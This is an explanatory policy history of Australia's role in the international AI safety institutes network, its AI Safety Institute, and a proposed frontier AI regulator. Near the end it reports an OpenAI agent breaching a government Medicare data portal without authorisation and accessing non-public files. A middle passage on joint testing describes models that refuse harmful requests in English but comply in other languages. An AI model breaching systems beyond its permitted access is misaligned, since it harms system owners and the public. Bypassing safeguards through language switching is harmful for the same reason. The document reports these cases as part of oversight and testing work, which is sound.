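In May 2024 the department said Australia would join the planned international network. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency, lists Australia among the ten members that founded the Network in San Francisco that November. The others were Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which took the first chair.

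Australia could join without an institute because membership was also open to other government offices. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) opens on behalf of the members' institutes and "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". Australia's office was the department itself. The department did not quite fit, because the statement also describes all the members as technical organisations, and the department was mainly a policy body that drew on outside researchers for technical work.

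The mission statement builds on the Seoul Statement of Intent, and its commitments are about as firm. The members "plan" to advance research on the risks of advanced AI, work towards common testing practices, help each other interpret test results, and include countries at all levels of development. They would share the results of domestic tests "as appropriate". The text does not require members to create an institute.

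### Australia's contributions to the Network

Australia's first contribution was funding for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. NIST reported in a fact sheet that CSIRO was investing A$2.2 million a year (about US$1.4 million) in identifying and reducing risks such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse material. This was part of more than US$11 million from governments and philanthropic bodies. The fact sheet doesn't make clear whether CSIRO's money was new or already in its budget.

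The subject suited Australia, since AI-generated disinformation had been one of Husic's main worries at Bletchley. The Network wanted researchers to test how well existing methods of marking AI-generated content survive tampering, develop new methods, and build safeguards that stop models from producing harmful material. Australia and Canada co-led the publication of the members' research agenda on AI-generated content, which came out around the time of the Network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025).

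The Network also ran joint testing exercises. Before the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean experts led a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The pilot covered the model's general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and its tendency to invent details when it should rely only on a supplied text. NIST reported that small differences in method could affect the results, a problem the Seoul signatories had hoped to reduce through compatible methods.

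The second exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. A model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in a language that is rarer in its training data. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), dated 10 February, the first day of the Paris summit, names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the exercise's leaders. Australia drew on researchers from Data61 (CSIRO's data science arm), the AI institute at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs.

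In July 2025 the Network published the third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. Australia contributed to both. An agent may do something dangerous, such as passing on private data, before giving a harmless final answer, so testers have to examine its steps as well as its answer. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. It lists the same five Australian organisations, although the department's report from Vancouver leaves out Harmony Intelligence.

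The United States is missing from the department's participant lists for both 2025 exercises, though it sent a representative to Vancouver.

In December 2025 the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping both "safety" and "institutes" from its name weeks after Australia had announced its own institute. The mid-2026 *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute describes the Network's current work as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. It mentions joint tests covering foundation models, languages and agents, the subjects of the 2024 and 2025 exercises.

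### The charge that Australia broke its word

On 24 March 2025, ahead of a federal election, a group of Australian AI experts published an open letter calling for a national AI safety institute and an AI Act. In the press release, republished by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), Greg Sadler, the coordinator of the campaign group Australians for AI Safety, said, "Australia is the only signatory that is yet to meet its obligations." Senator David Pocock had recommended an institute during a parliamentary inquiry the year before, but neither major party had taken a position.

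The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, brought the charge to a foreign policy audience on 8 April 2025 with the article *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*. The article urged Australia not to break commitments to partners such as Britain, South Korea and the European Union while global norms were eroding.

The Seoul Declaration gives this charge little support. According to the press release, the participants had committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes". Those words appear in the Declaration, but the signatories only expressed support for existing efforts to do so, so Sadler's word "obligations" is too strong.

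Australia was also probably not the only signatory in this position. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Declaration too, and neither was a founding member of the Network. Membership, including Australia's, doesn't prove whether a country had an institute, but the campaigners did not point to a German or Italian one.

They could reasonably have replied that the EU's AI Office covered both countries. But the AI Office is neither national nor called an institute, and counting it makes it harder to dismiss what Australia already had, such as CSIRO's responsible AI network. The AI Office was still much closer to a safety institute than CSIRO's network was.

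The critics had a better argument available that didn't depend on the exact wording. At Seoul, Australia endorsed a shared effort to test advanced AI and compare the results, but almost a year later it had not equipped itself to take part fully. It could send officials to meetings and recruit researchers for a particular exercise, but it had no dedicated body to retain that expertise between exercises or build the relationships with developers that give testers access to unreleased models. The philosopher Toby Ord, who supported the open letter, warned that Australia might have little say over AI systems that would increasingly affect its future.

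The Strategist also argued for an institute on security grounds. It said that US deregulation of the technology sector made American developers less likely to deal with severe risks at the source, and that a country that depended on others for technical knowledge could have that dependence used against it in negotiations. An institute was also politically easier than an AI Act. An American industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, X and Meta had just complained to the Trump administration about Australia's plans to regulate high-risk models, and a testing body would impose no rules on those companies.

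### The institute arrives

*Australia to establish AI safety institute* (Sinha, 2025) reports that the government announced an institute on 25 November 2025. At the press conference, both ministers adopted much of the critics' account of Seoul. Charlton said that in 2024 the government had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute at the Seoul AI Summit" and was now delivering on it. Ayres likewise called the institute a commitment Australia had signed up to at Seoul (*Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, Ayres, 2025).

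This goes beyond the text that Australia signed and the briefing that month, in which officials described only a commitment to collaborate. It also goes beyond the ministers' own press release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), which does not mention Seoul.

Politicians announcing a new body have a reason to present it as a promise kept, so the remarks are weak evidence of what the 2024 wording meant. They do make it difficult for the government to argue that its critics invented the commitment. By the ministers' own account, Australia still had a promise to fulfil in April 2025. But the Seoul texts set no deadline, so even by that account it is more accurate to say that the government was late in keeping its promise than that it broke it.

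The critics were pleased. Information Age's *Australia to establish AI safety institute* quoted Sadler as saying a world-leading institute would give Australia the expertise to understand advanced AI. Toby Walsh of UNSW responded with "Bravo!" He had previously said Australia "desperately" needed an institute.

Ayres did not give a budget that day. CommBank's *Australia's National AI plan released by federal government* (2025) later put it at A$29.9 million. A departmental table, published as Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, gives the better figure of A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The later funding is ongoing, so the government intended the institute to be permanent.

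The Australian institute's budget is small for the job. Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), published on her website, compares it with the British institute's budget, which is 16 times larger, and credits the larger budget for Britain's early access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The money surely helped, but Britain had also spent two more years building relations with the developers.

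The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and is not an independent agency. According to the department's *National AI Plan* (2025), it deals with both "upstream" risks, which come from what models can do and how developers build them, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses an AI system. It tests models and advises ministers and regulators, but existing regulators remain responsible for harms in their own fields. Its upstream work is close to the frontier AI work that governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, while its downstream work continues Australia's older concern with how people use AI.

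Ayres had expected the institute to be running early in 2026, but progress seems to have been slow. In April, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still listed "establishing" it among the government's measures, and on 22 July Fraser (2026) described the appointment of its general manager as recent.

By the middle of the year, the institute had its own technical specialists and was working with CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. It also had memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies on safety and security, and had taken over Australia's role in the Network. Its website cites the Seoul Declaration as confirming a commitment "to advance the science of AI safety", which is closer to the original wording than what Charlton said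 at the launch.

### From mandatory guardrails to a proposed regulator

The second demand in the experts' letter was for an AI Act. After Seoul, Husic consulted on a paper that proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. According to The Strategist, the consultation raised the possibility of an Australian AI Act, aligned with the EU's approach, that would impose basic requirements on high-risk models. The Act would have put into law the mandatory safeguards that the government had earlier promised to consider, but no such law followed.

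The National AI Plan, which Ayres and Charlton released in December 2025, instead kept existing laws on matters such as privacy, consumer protection and online safety as the foundation for regulating AI. The government would amend those laws where it found gaps, which the new institute would help to identify. The government also promised in the plan that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if further regulation proves necessary.

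This approach lets regulators who know their own fields act without waiting for a new statute. It is less suited to frontier models, whose risks may begin before anyone uses them in a regulated field. One expert in Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, a collection of responses to the plan, worried that technology companies might take the reliance on existing law as a sign that profit could come before Australians' safety. The expert wanted the government to treat safety as a top priority instead of a "lower-order action".

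The plan lists the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts as evidence of Australia's international commitment to safe AI. It relies on existing law, but doesn't present this as a way of carrying out any of those texts.

In July 2026 the government turned back towards legislation, though at first mostly on other subjects. Albanese set up an Office of AI in his own department on 15 July and promised Australian standards for AI. The announcement concentrated on data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently, and on protecting artists' work from AI training. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the office would draft the standards and that a bill would probably reach parliament in early 2027.

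A week later, Ayres, Leigh and Charlton announced AI safety priorities. Those that Fraser lists include a digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work, surveillance pricing (charging customers different prices based on data about them) and the government's use of automated decisions. All of these concern how companies and agencies use AI, and none is specifically about severe risks from frontier models.

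By then, an AI agent from OpenAI had already broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public-facing portal for data on the national health insurance scheme. The breach, on 18 June 2026, would change the government's approach. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reported that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, in what could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent did not reach individuals' medical records, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The government learned of the breach only in September, almost three months later. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response.

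On 10 November Albanese announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator. It would enforce standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and deployment, manage serious risks, and quickly tell the government about incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developers' intentions. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White reports that the requirements also include third-party evaluation and continuing disclosure of companies' safety frameworks.

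This differs substantially from the policy Australia took to Seoul. The earlier proposals started from high-risk uses, while the new duties would apply to companies with frontier models, whatever people use them for. They would also legally require things that companies had promised voluntarily at Seoul, such as publishing safety frameworks. In substance, the regulator is a much better example of the frontier AI frameworks mentioned in the Seoul Ministerial Statement than anything Australia had done before.

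Albanese did not present the regulator that way. He described it as a response to the OpenAI breach and called Australia a "first mover". Ministers appear to have explicitly described only one of these domestic measures, the AI Safety Institute, as fulfilling a Seoul commitment.

Parliament has not yet legislated for the regulator. The government intends to include the new duties in the national AI standards, so the bill may come early in 2027 if the July timetable holds. It has not yet said how large the penalties would be. It has also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that these include considering criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. The review also suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct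 by their models.

Officials say the AI Safety Institute would do the independent assessments of models. That would be a much larger job than contributing to joint exercises, and the government set the institute's budget a year before it proposed the regulator. Prins Ralston's professional body, the Australian Computer Society, has asked where the qualified testers will come from.
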